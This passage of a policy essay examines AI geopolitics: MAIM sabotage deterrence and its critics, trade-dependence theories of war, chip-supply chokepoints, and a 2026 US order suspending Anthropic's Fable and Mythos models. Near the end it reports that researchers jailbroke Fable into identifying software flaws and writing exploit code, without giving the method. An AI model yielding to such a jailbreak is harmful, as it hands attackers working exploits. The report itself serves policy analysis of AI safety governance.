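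1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed all others, perhaps even nuclear powers.
2. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger anyway.
3. Rivals cannot trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
4. They are able to sabotage the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and a fragile supply chain.
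5. They will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, with mild measures at first and harsher ones if those fail.
6. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the weapon, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

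The argument is partly a forecast and partly advice. States should discuss which projects they would not tolerate, let each other verify what they are building, and put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for AI dominance.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will believe American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. These estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

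For an allied middle power, the first probability might be just as high, since it would be even weaker than China next to an American superintelligence. The other two would be far lower. Delaney expects Washington to settle partly because China could slow its own AI in return. South Korea has no frontier programme to slow and cannot promise that China will stop. If the last two probabilities were each 10%, which is only a guess, the overall probability would be under 1%.

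Russia, a middle power because of its arms, is harder to dismiss as a possible attacker. Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack than China, since it cannot compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country in this position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Both judgements suggest that the middle powers most likely to attack are those with the least to lose from a break with the United States.

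### Too many targets and no clear moment

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded to the proposal within the month. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, including that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move a training run elsewhere.

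Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and the heat they give off, that most laboratories have remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The two sides are partly discussing different targets. A single training run may depend on a handful of sites, while a national AI industry depends on hundreds. Sabotage could plausibly spoil a training run, but it seems unlikely to stop a national industry for long.

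The industry is also concentrating some of its computing power in very large campuses, which Vogt and Kollars expect to become high-value targets in future wars (*Data Center Warfare*, 2026). This concentration helps an attacker with long-range missiles but does little for most middle powers, which could reach an American campus only by hacking or through agents on the ground. Most of the middle powers that could strike American data centres abroad have no dispute with the host countries.

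An attacker must also decide when to strike, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which the leader can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. This distinction is clear in principle but could be hard to apply, because a laboratory could pass from one kind of research to the other over many months, with a few people still approving decisions that AI systems in effect make.

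David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about deterring an attack, but it is less convincing about deterring research, which companies do every day and most governments encourage.

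Mazarr's deeper disagreement is about how the technology will develop. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and its benefits to take years to reach factories and armies. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest, and little reason to attack at any point. The fear behind MAIM would be much better founded if recursive self-improvement gave one country a large lead within months.

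The lack of a clear threshold for an attack may be an even bigger problem for a middle power than for China. China is close enough behind the leader to notice when the gap suddenly widens, whereas a middle power has been far behind for years. It cares most about whether the leader still needs its chips, machines or land, and that need may fade without any event that would justify an attack to the middle power's voters.

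### Seeing what the leader is doing

Even a clear threshold is useless to a government that cannot tell whether the leader has crossed it, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Satellites and trade records reveal chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much and leave few traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than rival American models.

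Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because the secrets that reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence may help the spying country build it.

A government could see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage what is actually a national cloud-computing project. In another, they miss a new kind of model, and China gets superintelligence first. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, since a government that thinks one missed warning could be catastrophic will act on weak evidence.

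Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the odds of conflict, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That answers the charge that MAIM created the problem. They want inspections and other verification to improve the information, but until those exist, an attack is just as risky.

Most middle powers have smaller intelligence services than China, so they would be more likely to misjudge the leader. Some allies learn more about the leader by cooperating with it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests leading American models alongside its American counterpart. An attack would probably end that access, so the attacker would know even less about how quickly the leader was recovering.

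### Whether the threat would change the leader's mind

A threat of sabotage works best if the leader would lose less by stopping than by carrying on. The RAND critics doubt that it would, because a government determined to have superintelligence would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having a rival wreck it. It may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Mazarr adds that a country that reaches superintelligence first could then prevent the attack, which gives the leader a reason to hurry.

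Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even such a government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it also refused inspections and ignored milder sabotage, others would know that it was hostile and could plan accordingly. They concede a good deal to the critics here, because the spending slows the leader only for a while but makes its data centres permanently harder to attack.

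Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation could deter the attacker. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence also worked partly because everyone could see who had launched a missile and could count on a devastating reply, but sabotage of an AI project might fail, and the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

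Secret sabotage may suit a superpower that only wants the project to stop. A middle power usually wants something more specific, such as continued access to AI or a promise to leave it alone, and it cannot ask for this anonymously. It loses the leader's trade and protection if it admits to the sabotage, but if it denies responsibility, the leader will not know whose demands to meet and may punish China or some innocent partner. Secrecy would lower the attacker's losses, K, but would also remove most of the attack's bargaining value.

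Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. There are signs that opinion is shifting in Washington. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a September 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI first. The note also records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. If the leading AI power began to treat data centres as legitimate targets, it would find it harder to persuade others that its own were off limits.

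RAND researchers favour making attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, conceal and defend its own infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when each superpower felt safer once its forces could survive a surprise attack.

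Resilience would lower p and make an attack less tempting. It would also make the leader less vulnerable to partners it later betrayed, which is one reason some middle powers might prefer agreed kill switches to an American AI industry that nobody outside the United States could stop.

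## When trade prevents attack and when it provokes it

In the model of a middle power's choice, trade is only a benefit, so a partner that earns more from cooperation loses more by attacking. Liberal theorists of international relations take roughly this view. Realists disagree. They think states must put their own security first because no world government protects them, and they argue that a state dependent on others for vital goods is vulnerable and may fight to escape that dependence. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both claims.

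### How trade could keep the peace

The simplest liberal argument is that war interrupts trade, so a state that gains a lot from trade loses a lot of income by fighting. Norman Angell made this argument famous shortly before the First World War, and Richard Rosecrance later updated it for the nuclear age.

*Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland, 2015) traces a gap in the argument to later theorists. If one partner needs the trade much more than the other, it has good reason to avoid war, but the other partner knows this and can threaten it more freely. Trade could then make one state gentler and the other more aggressive, with no clear effect on the risk of war. The argument also assumes, as most realists do, that war ends trade. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Levy and Barbieri, 1999) examines this assumption because enemies have sometimes gone on trading. The assumption probably holds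 for frontier AI, since the leader can switch off a foreign customer's access from home.

Another argument is that trade lets states show resolve without fighting. A government that imposes sanctions also hurts its own exporters and consumers, which shows that it cares about the dispute. For example, if the Netherlands stopped shipping chip-making machines to the United States for a month, Washington would learn more about Dutch resolve than it would from a speech. But this helps only if the danger comes from one side underestimating the other's resolve. It does little about the commitment problem, because better information does not solve that problem.

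Trade also creates groups that profit from peace. Bankers almost always prefer peace to war, according to Jonathan Kirshner, whose work Copeland summarises. McDonald argues in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* that private property and competitive markets make leaders more responsive to the public. Where markets are less free, exporters are weaker and high tariffs can give a ruler money for war. But trade also harms some groups, such as American workers who compete with Chinese imports. They may press Congress for restrictions, and the Chinese government may then expect harsher ones to follow. AI could create the same pressure on a larger scale if it puts many people out of work.

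### Dependence as a source of power

The power to stop trade gives a state influence over any partner that would struggle to replace that trade, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s, for example, Germany bought so much from the small countries of south-eastern Europe that they depended on it as a customer. Trade worth $20 billion a year is 2% of a $1 trillion economy but less than 0.1% of a $30 trillion one, so stopping it would hurt the smaller country far more.

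A country's power over its trading partners depends partly on how much they trade and partly on how hard the goods are to replace. *International Power* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation NBER, measures this power between pairs of countries over the past 20 years. In its measure, one country has power over another if the second depends more on imports from the first than the other way round, and imports that are hard to replace count for more. A small country that makes an irreplaceable machine can therefore have more power than its share of trade suggests.

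Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state makes itself less vulnerable by using trade to stockpile resources and shift its purchases towards reliable partners. In a column for interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same behaviour today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

Hirschman's later essay *Beyond asymmetry* criticised his 1945 book for stopping at dependence and not asking how a weaker country might escape it. Dependence is a constant concern for the small country but only one of many for the large one, so the small country may work harder to end it than the large one does to preserve it. That is encouraging for middle powers if they have time, but less so if the leader's AI improves faster than they can build alternatives.

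### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Hirschman explains why dependence gives the stronger partner power, but he doesn't explain when the weaker one would fight. Copeland argues that a dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue, and becomes dangerous when it expects its partner to cut it off.

Copeland (1996), in an article also called *Economic Interdependence and War*, illustrates this with a state whose economy produces 100 units without trade. Open trade with a partner raises output to 110, but the state has to specialise, for instance by building factories that run on imported oil. If the partner then stops trading, output falls to 85. Liberals count the 10 units gained from trade, while realists worry about the 15 lost if it ends. Copeland adds the two together, so the state's dependence is 25.

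The chance that trade stays open, q, determines whether this dependence leads to peace or war. Compared with never having traded, the state's expected gain from staying at peace is 10q − 15(1 − q), or 25q − 15, so trade is worth having only if q is above 60%. Below that, the state expects to lose from peace but might still prefer it to war. If it values a war at −5, it stays peaceful until q falls below 40%. It then attacks because it expects to lose less from war than from waiting.

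In this calculation, a state weighs the trade it expects rather than the trade it has now. It may attack while trade is booming if it expects to be cut off next year, and it may cooperate while trade is tiny if it expects growth. Copeland's example of the second case is the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, which traded little with the West but wanted Western technology. It became more cooperative when President Nixon seemed able to deliver more trade. Then Watergate weakened Nixon, Congress reasserted itself, and Soviet hopes faded. Copeland thinks this had much to do with the failure of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers.

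A dependent state can also try to improve its prospects by making concessions, but its partner may demand too much. In Copeland's extreme case, the partner demands that the state disarm and accept occupation. The partner has a reason to be moderate, because each trade restriction makes the dependent state more suspicious and may lead it to act in ways that bring further restrictions. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

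*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three political scientists' criticisms of the book and Copeland's reply. Patrick Shea objects that a state can undo its specialisation and climb back from 85 to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals will keep growing in the meantime. If they have reached 115, 120 and 130 by the time the state is back at 100, it will be weaker relative to them, which is what matters for its security. This reply would be even stronger if AI made some economies grow much faster than others.

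Richard Maass asks why the less dependent state would trade if trade helps its partner catch up. Copeland thinks this state accepts the relative loss in exchange for leverage it can use to secure its partner's cooperation. Copeland's example is American trade with China from 1985 to 2010.

### Germany before 1914

The First World War is the obvious problem for the liberal view, because the European powers were trading more than ever when it began. Realists also have trouble explaining it, because trade between those powers had been high for 30 years without a war.

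Copeland attributes the timing of the First World War to Germany's expectations about trade. Germany needed foreign raw materials and markets, and its leaders thought Britain would turn to imperial preference, meaning tariffs favouring goods from within the British Empire. Britain had reasons to do so, because German industry increasingly threatened its own and because it wanted to support France and Russia. Through war, Germany could gain control over the materials and markets it expected to lose.

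Angell and Rosecrance argue instead that trade gave Germany every reason to stay at peace, but European leaders did not understand how much a war would cost. The leaders were preoccupied with national ambition and the balance of power, and expected the fighting to be over quickly. Copeland complains that this explanation is almost impossible to disprove, because one can say of any war between trading partners that the leaders failed to see their own interests.

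Copeland's account has difficulties too. Joseph Chamberlain did campaign for imperial preference from 1903, but the Conservatives lost the 1906 election badly and Britain still had free trade in the summer of 1914. German leaders could have feared a later change, but the danger had hardly become more immediate. Germany also went to war against Russia and France first, and hoped that Britain would stay out. Fear of Russia's growing army, the standard motive for preventive war, explains this better. Worry about trade probably made German leaders more pessimistic, but it is hard to show that it decided their choice to go to war.

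### Japan in 1941

Japan fits the theory better. It bought most of its oil from the United States. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and stopped the oil. Japan could not simply buy oil elsewhere, because the United States could also obstruct its trade with other countries. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

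Shea objects that if Japan had acted on expectations, it would have attacked before the embargo, not four months after it. But Japan's expectations could still change after the oil had stopped. Copeland points out that the Japanese government tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions lifted, and moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way.

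The main rival explanation, which Copeland associates with Snyder and others, is that a militarist culture took over Japan after 1930 and led it into an irrational war. Copeland finds little sign of this in the records of the government's conferences in 1940 and 1941. Opinions differed, those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks, and the Emperor and his ministers accepted war only as the lesser evil.

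Benjamin Fordham doubts that such records can settle the question, because they show only what the people in the room said, and assassinations and other pressures had already helped decide who those people were. The leaders who remained cared so much about Japan's status as a great power that they chose a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have chosen differently. This is a good objection, but it doesn't rule out Copeland's explanation. Militarism helps explain Japan's presence in China and Indochina, while the embargo helps explain why it attacked the United States that December.

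Monteiro and Debs offer another economic account of the Second World War, which puts more weight on limits to a state's growth. A country has to invest before it can trade or grow, and a stronger country may be able to prevent that investment. In their theory, a weaker state may prefer war even if it is rising. The danger is greater if institutions do little to constrain the stronger state and the weaker one has only a small sphere of influence. An AI leader that kept chips from its partners might create the same problem, even if it still sold them finished AI services.

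Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept the oil embargo because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was then struggling to stop Hitler's invasion. Roosevelt knew that Japan would probably attack to the south instead. Peaceful trade with Japan would have meant helping to defeat a country the United States needed. Similarly, an AI leader might cut off a friendly middle power because of what China could gain from the connection, and good behaviour towards Washington would not then restore access.

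### The statistical evidence

Copeland counts 40 periods of crisis, war or easing rivalry between great powers from 1790 to 1991. By his count, trade expectations at least partly explain 65% of them, the realist argument about vulnerability 28%, and the liberal argument about lost income 7%. (A case can count for more than one theory.) Fordham makes two strong objections, that Copeland settled some cases in a few sentences and that the sample leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. If trade kept those two from fighting, Copeland's method would not detect it.

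Statistical studies avoid that problem by including pairs of states that stayed at peace. They typically compare pairs year by year to test whether those that trade more have fewer militarised disputes. These disputes involve threats, displays or uses of force, and most end well short of war.

*The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) studied "politically relevant" pairs of states, mainly neighbours and pairs that include a major power, from 1950 to 1985. It concluded that scholars had underrated the peaceful effects of trade. *The Liberal Peace* (Oneal, Oneal and colleagues, 1996) had already found such an effect for the same years. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) extended the period to 1885–1992 and found that trade still significantly reduced disputes, so the result was not just a product of the Cold War. Disputes were also less likely if one state was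 much more powerful than the other.

Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. The data covered 14,341 pair-years, with 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely, whether or not the two sides depended on each other equally. Trade had no detectable influence on wars, but with only about one war for every thousand pair-years, even a fairly large influence would be hard to detect.

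Much of this disagreement comes from how the two sides measured dependence. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by the size of its economy, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Suppose two countries each have an economy of 100 units. The first has total trade of 10, including 5 with one neighbour, and the second has total trade of 100, including 10 with the same neighbour. The second country is twice as dependent on the neighbour by Oneal and Russett's measure (10% against 5%), but the first is five times as dependent by Barbieri's (50% against 10%). Barbieri's measure therefore tends to give high scores to closed economies, and the difference between the measures is enough to explain the opposite findings.

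Russett and Oneal (1999) replied to Barbieri and other critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data for 1950–92, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict. But their 1997 result applies only to politically relevant pairs of countries. Most other pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, trade little and have no prospect of fighting.

*The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) argues that open capital markets matter more than trade in goods. Investors can leave a country quickly, so a government whose threats frighten them away visibly accepts an economic loss, which makes the threats believable. When measures of financial and monetary ties are added to tests like Oneal and Russett's, they are usually significant, while trade and shared democracy become marginal or insignificant. A middle power with large investments in American data centres may therefore have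 a stronger tie to the leading power than one that only buys AI services.

The theory is also unsettled. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, noted that the newest formal models at the time predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, or even increase it, although much of the empirical work found a direct link. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because companies prefer to trade with countries they expect to stay at peace with their own. Trade probably goes with fewer disputes among states that might otherwise fight, but the evidence about wars is thin.

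The evidence is even thinner for AI. These studies cover disputes between whole states over decades, and none includes a partner whose economy might grow many times faster than the rest. Copeland tested great powers of roughly similar strength and deliberately left out very unequal pairs, because a state far stronger than its neighbour may find conquest profitable however good the prospects for trade. A leading AI power with a decisive strategic advantage would be in that position.

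### Expected access to AI

If Copeland is right, a middle power's restraint depends less on how much AI it buys today than on how much it expects to be able to buy later. Suppose one country gains 10 a year from the leader's AI but expects a cut-off after two years, which would leave it 15 a year worse off than if it had never used the technology. Its expected net loss over ten years is 100. Even if that annual loss shrinks by 3 each year, as Shea's objection suggests it might, the net loss is still 25. A second country gains nothing yet but expects 10 a year from the third year on, or 80 in all. The second country therefore has far more reason to keep the peace, even though it trades less with the leader today.

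This is why the temporary suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 mattered more than the lost business, because it gave every allied government a reason to lower its estimate of q. A cut-off would also do more damage as countries reorganised their hospitals, tax offices and armed forces around foreign models. Relying more on the leader's AI therefore gives a country more reason to refrain from attacking while access looks secure, but less once access is in doubt.

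Unlike Japan, which could hope to capture oil fields and use the oil, a country that bombs a data centre destroys what it has lost access to. A middle power that expects a cut-off is more likely to buy Chinese models, steal an American one or stop supplying chips than to attack. An attack would make sense mainly if the middle power also feared what the leader would do with its AI, or thought the threat of further damage could force the leader to restore access.

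The leader may also come to expect that its partners will withhold machines, memory and chips. It would then have the motive that Copeland attributes to Germany and Japan, with far more power to act on it. Davidson's advice that middle powers be ready to sell their chips and equipment to China could therefore backfire if Washington took the preparations as a sign that the cut-off was coming anyway.

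## What each side can withhold: chips, machines and access to AI models

In Copeland's theory, a dependent state becomes dangerous when it expects its partner to cut it off. The leader and the middle powers each control goods or services that the other would struggle to replace. These goods and services differ in how quickly a cut-off would hurt and in who can order one.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

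Hirschman studied dependence between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at whole networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A few nodes, called hubs, end up with far more ties than the rest, because newcomers prefer to connect to well-connected nodes and many services become more useful as more people join. Users then find it hard to leave a hub unless everyone else leaves too.

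SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between banks, grew in this way. In the 1970s, First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system. Its competitors did not want to depend on a rival, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT. It became a much bigger hub than the one they had avoided, expanding from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

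A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do this, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could use it as a chokepoint only with European agreement. Much of the internet runs through American companies, but in 2019 the United States had no institutions for cutting other states off from it.

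American companies run the leading AI models, so the United States clearly has jurisdiction over them. The panopticon effect takes almost no extra effort, because customers already send their documents and code to the model's owner. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to catch misuse. A foreign ministry using the model would therefore leave a month of its questions with an American company, and American authorities might be able to demand them. Until June 2026, it was less certain whether Washington could also shut foreigners out.

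Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected these imbalances to shrink as competitors filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman accept that networks may change in the long run, but think they resist change in the short and medium term. Their argument does not cover commodities with many suppliers. AI models fall between these two cases. A customer can replace most of them with models a few months older, including open Chinese models that it can run on its own machines, but it has no substitute for the very best.

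### Machines, chips, memory and materials

A factory making AI chips coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, then prints patterns on it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Another plant packages the finished processor with stacks of fast memory. The middle powers dominate each of these steps. The shares below are approximate. The chip manufacturing and memory shares are 2025 estimates from the market researchers TrendForce and Counterpoint, and the photoresist share is a common industry estimate.

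| | Share of world supply | Main companies | What the leader could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, all | ASML | Machines already in factories |
| Contract chip manufacturing | Taiwan, about 70% from one company | TSMC | Intel, Samsung and TSMC's own plants in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 80% | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron, an American company |
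| Advanced photoresist | Japan, about 90% | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | A few months' stock |

None of these cut-offs would stop an American data centre on the first day. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024. Machines already installed would keep printing chips, but they need ASML's parts and engineers and would probably begin to falter within months. Photoresist spoils, so factories cannot store years' worth of it. Memory is hard to replace quickly because Micron has only about a fifth of the market and new plants take years. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, for example, is much worse if the company cannot buy foreign memory.

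A dispute between Japan and South Korea suggests that stocks and substitutes can do much to keep chip factories running when a supplier restricts exports. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing on photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Korean companies used their stocks, bought photoresist made in Belgium and helped domestic suppliers expand, and their factories kept running. But Japan still granted some licences, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if exports stopped completely.

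China's experience suggests that EUV machines are hard to replace. It has had no access to them since 2019 and has spent heavily on developing its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had a prototype, but that it had not yet produced working chips. The United States would find it easier to build a replacement because ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, but it would still need the optics, which Zeiss makes in Germany.

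The chokepoints are also poorly located for a middle power acting alone against Washington. Most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, which make the leader's chips and memory. If the Netherlands stopped sales to the United States but not to other countries, most of Nvidia's supply would continue. To do serious damage, it would also have to cut off Taiwan or persuade Taiwan to join in. Taiwan could hurt the United States most and soonest, but it relies on American weapons to deter China, so it is perhaps the least likely of the four to try.

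### Who can give the orders

Chatham House calls ASML's monopoly a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. The Dutch government's power over the company comes from export licences, not ownership. ASML's shares trade in Amsterdam and New York, and large American funds are among the holders. Taiwan's government is TSMC's largest shareholder with about 6%, while foreign investors own most of the company. Family-led conglomerates control the Korean memory makers. Japan has gone furthest towards state control, with a state-backed fund buying JSR outright in 2024. All these companies earn much of their money from American customers and would fight an order to stop selling to them.

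American law can also restrict whom these companies supply. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can require a licence for goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. When the United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had already kept ASML from exporting its EUV machines to China.

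These powers let Washington block sales but not force them. It can stop ASML from selling to China, but it has no comparable power to make ASML sell to Intel if the Dutch government refuses a licence. American law therefore weakens the middle powers' threat to sell to China instead much more than it weakens their threat to embargo the United States. If the Dutch government let ASML supply China, the United States could punish the company through its American parts, staff and customers.

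### Models, cloud services and chips

The leader can withhold chips too. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, so Washington can stop a shipment as well as Taipei. The Biden administration's diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on chip imports, and put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. Leicht notes that this drew no meaningful public reaction in those countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule, partly to allow a deal with the United Arab Emirates. An embargo on chips, like one on Dutch machines, does its harm slowly because those already delivered keep working.

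Cloud services can stop much faster, and many more people would notice. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official European figures showing that foreign suppliers provide over 80% of the EU's technology and 70% of its cloud services. A hospital can manage without the newest AI model, but losing access to patient records stored in an American cloud would be an emergency. Cutting off cloud services would also be the most expensive threat to carry out, since few foreign customers would trust an American cloud company afterwards.

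Leicht had predicted that the United States might one day control who could use its AI models over the internet, and called this a "brazen" but forceful lever.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks.

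Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, a notice that places a licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

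Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

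Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller explanation. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If so, foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

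The government gave only a brief explanation for its decisions. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told reporters that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

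Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 30 June only American organisations had regained access to Mythos, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners.

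Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether using a model counts as an "export". The department withdrew the order without settling that question.

In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States turned out to have the institution it needed, or at least one that a company would obey within hours. But Americans lost access to the models along with everyone else, and the order also covered foreign staff on whom Anthropic depends to build new ones. Both problems gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If AI companies learned to verify their users' nationality, fewer Americans would lose access, and a second cut-off could then last much longer.

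### How allies responded

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British hospitals and companies lost access to the model too, as the member of parliament Al Carns complained. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder.

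G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days after the order. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI, Newsday (2026) reported. He pleaded for continued access, warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut customers off, and promised more money for French AI. Diplomats told reporters that the leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to favour fair access, but Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the summit did not address important questions about the use of American and Chinese AI.

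The controls did little practical harm. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and that most European businesses did not need the very best model. Shamir also correctly expected the controls not to last. The greater harm was to expectations, and it extended beyond Anthropic because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

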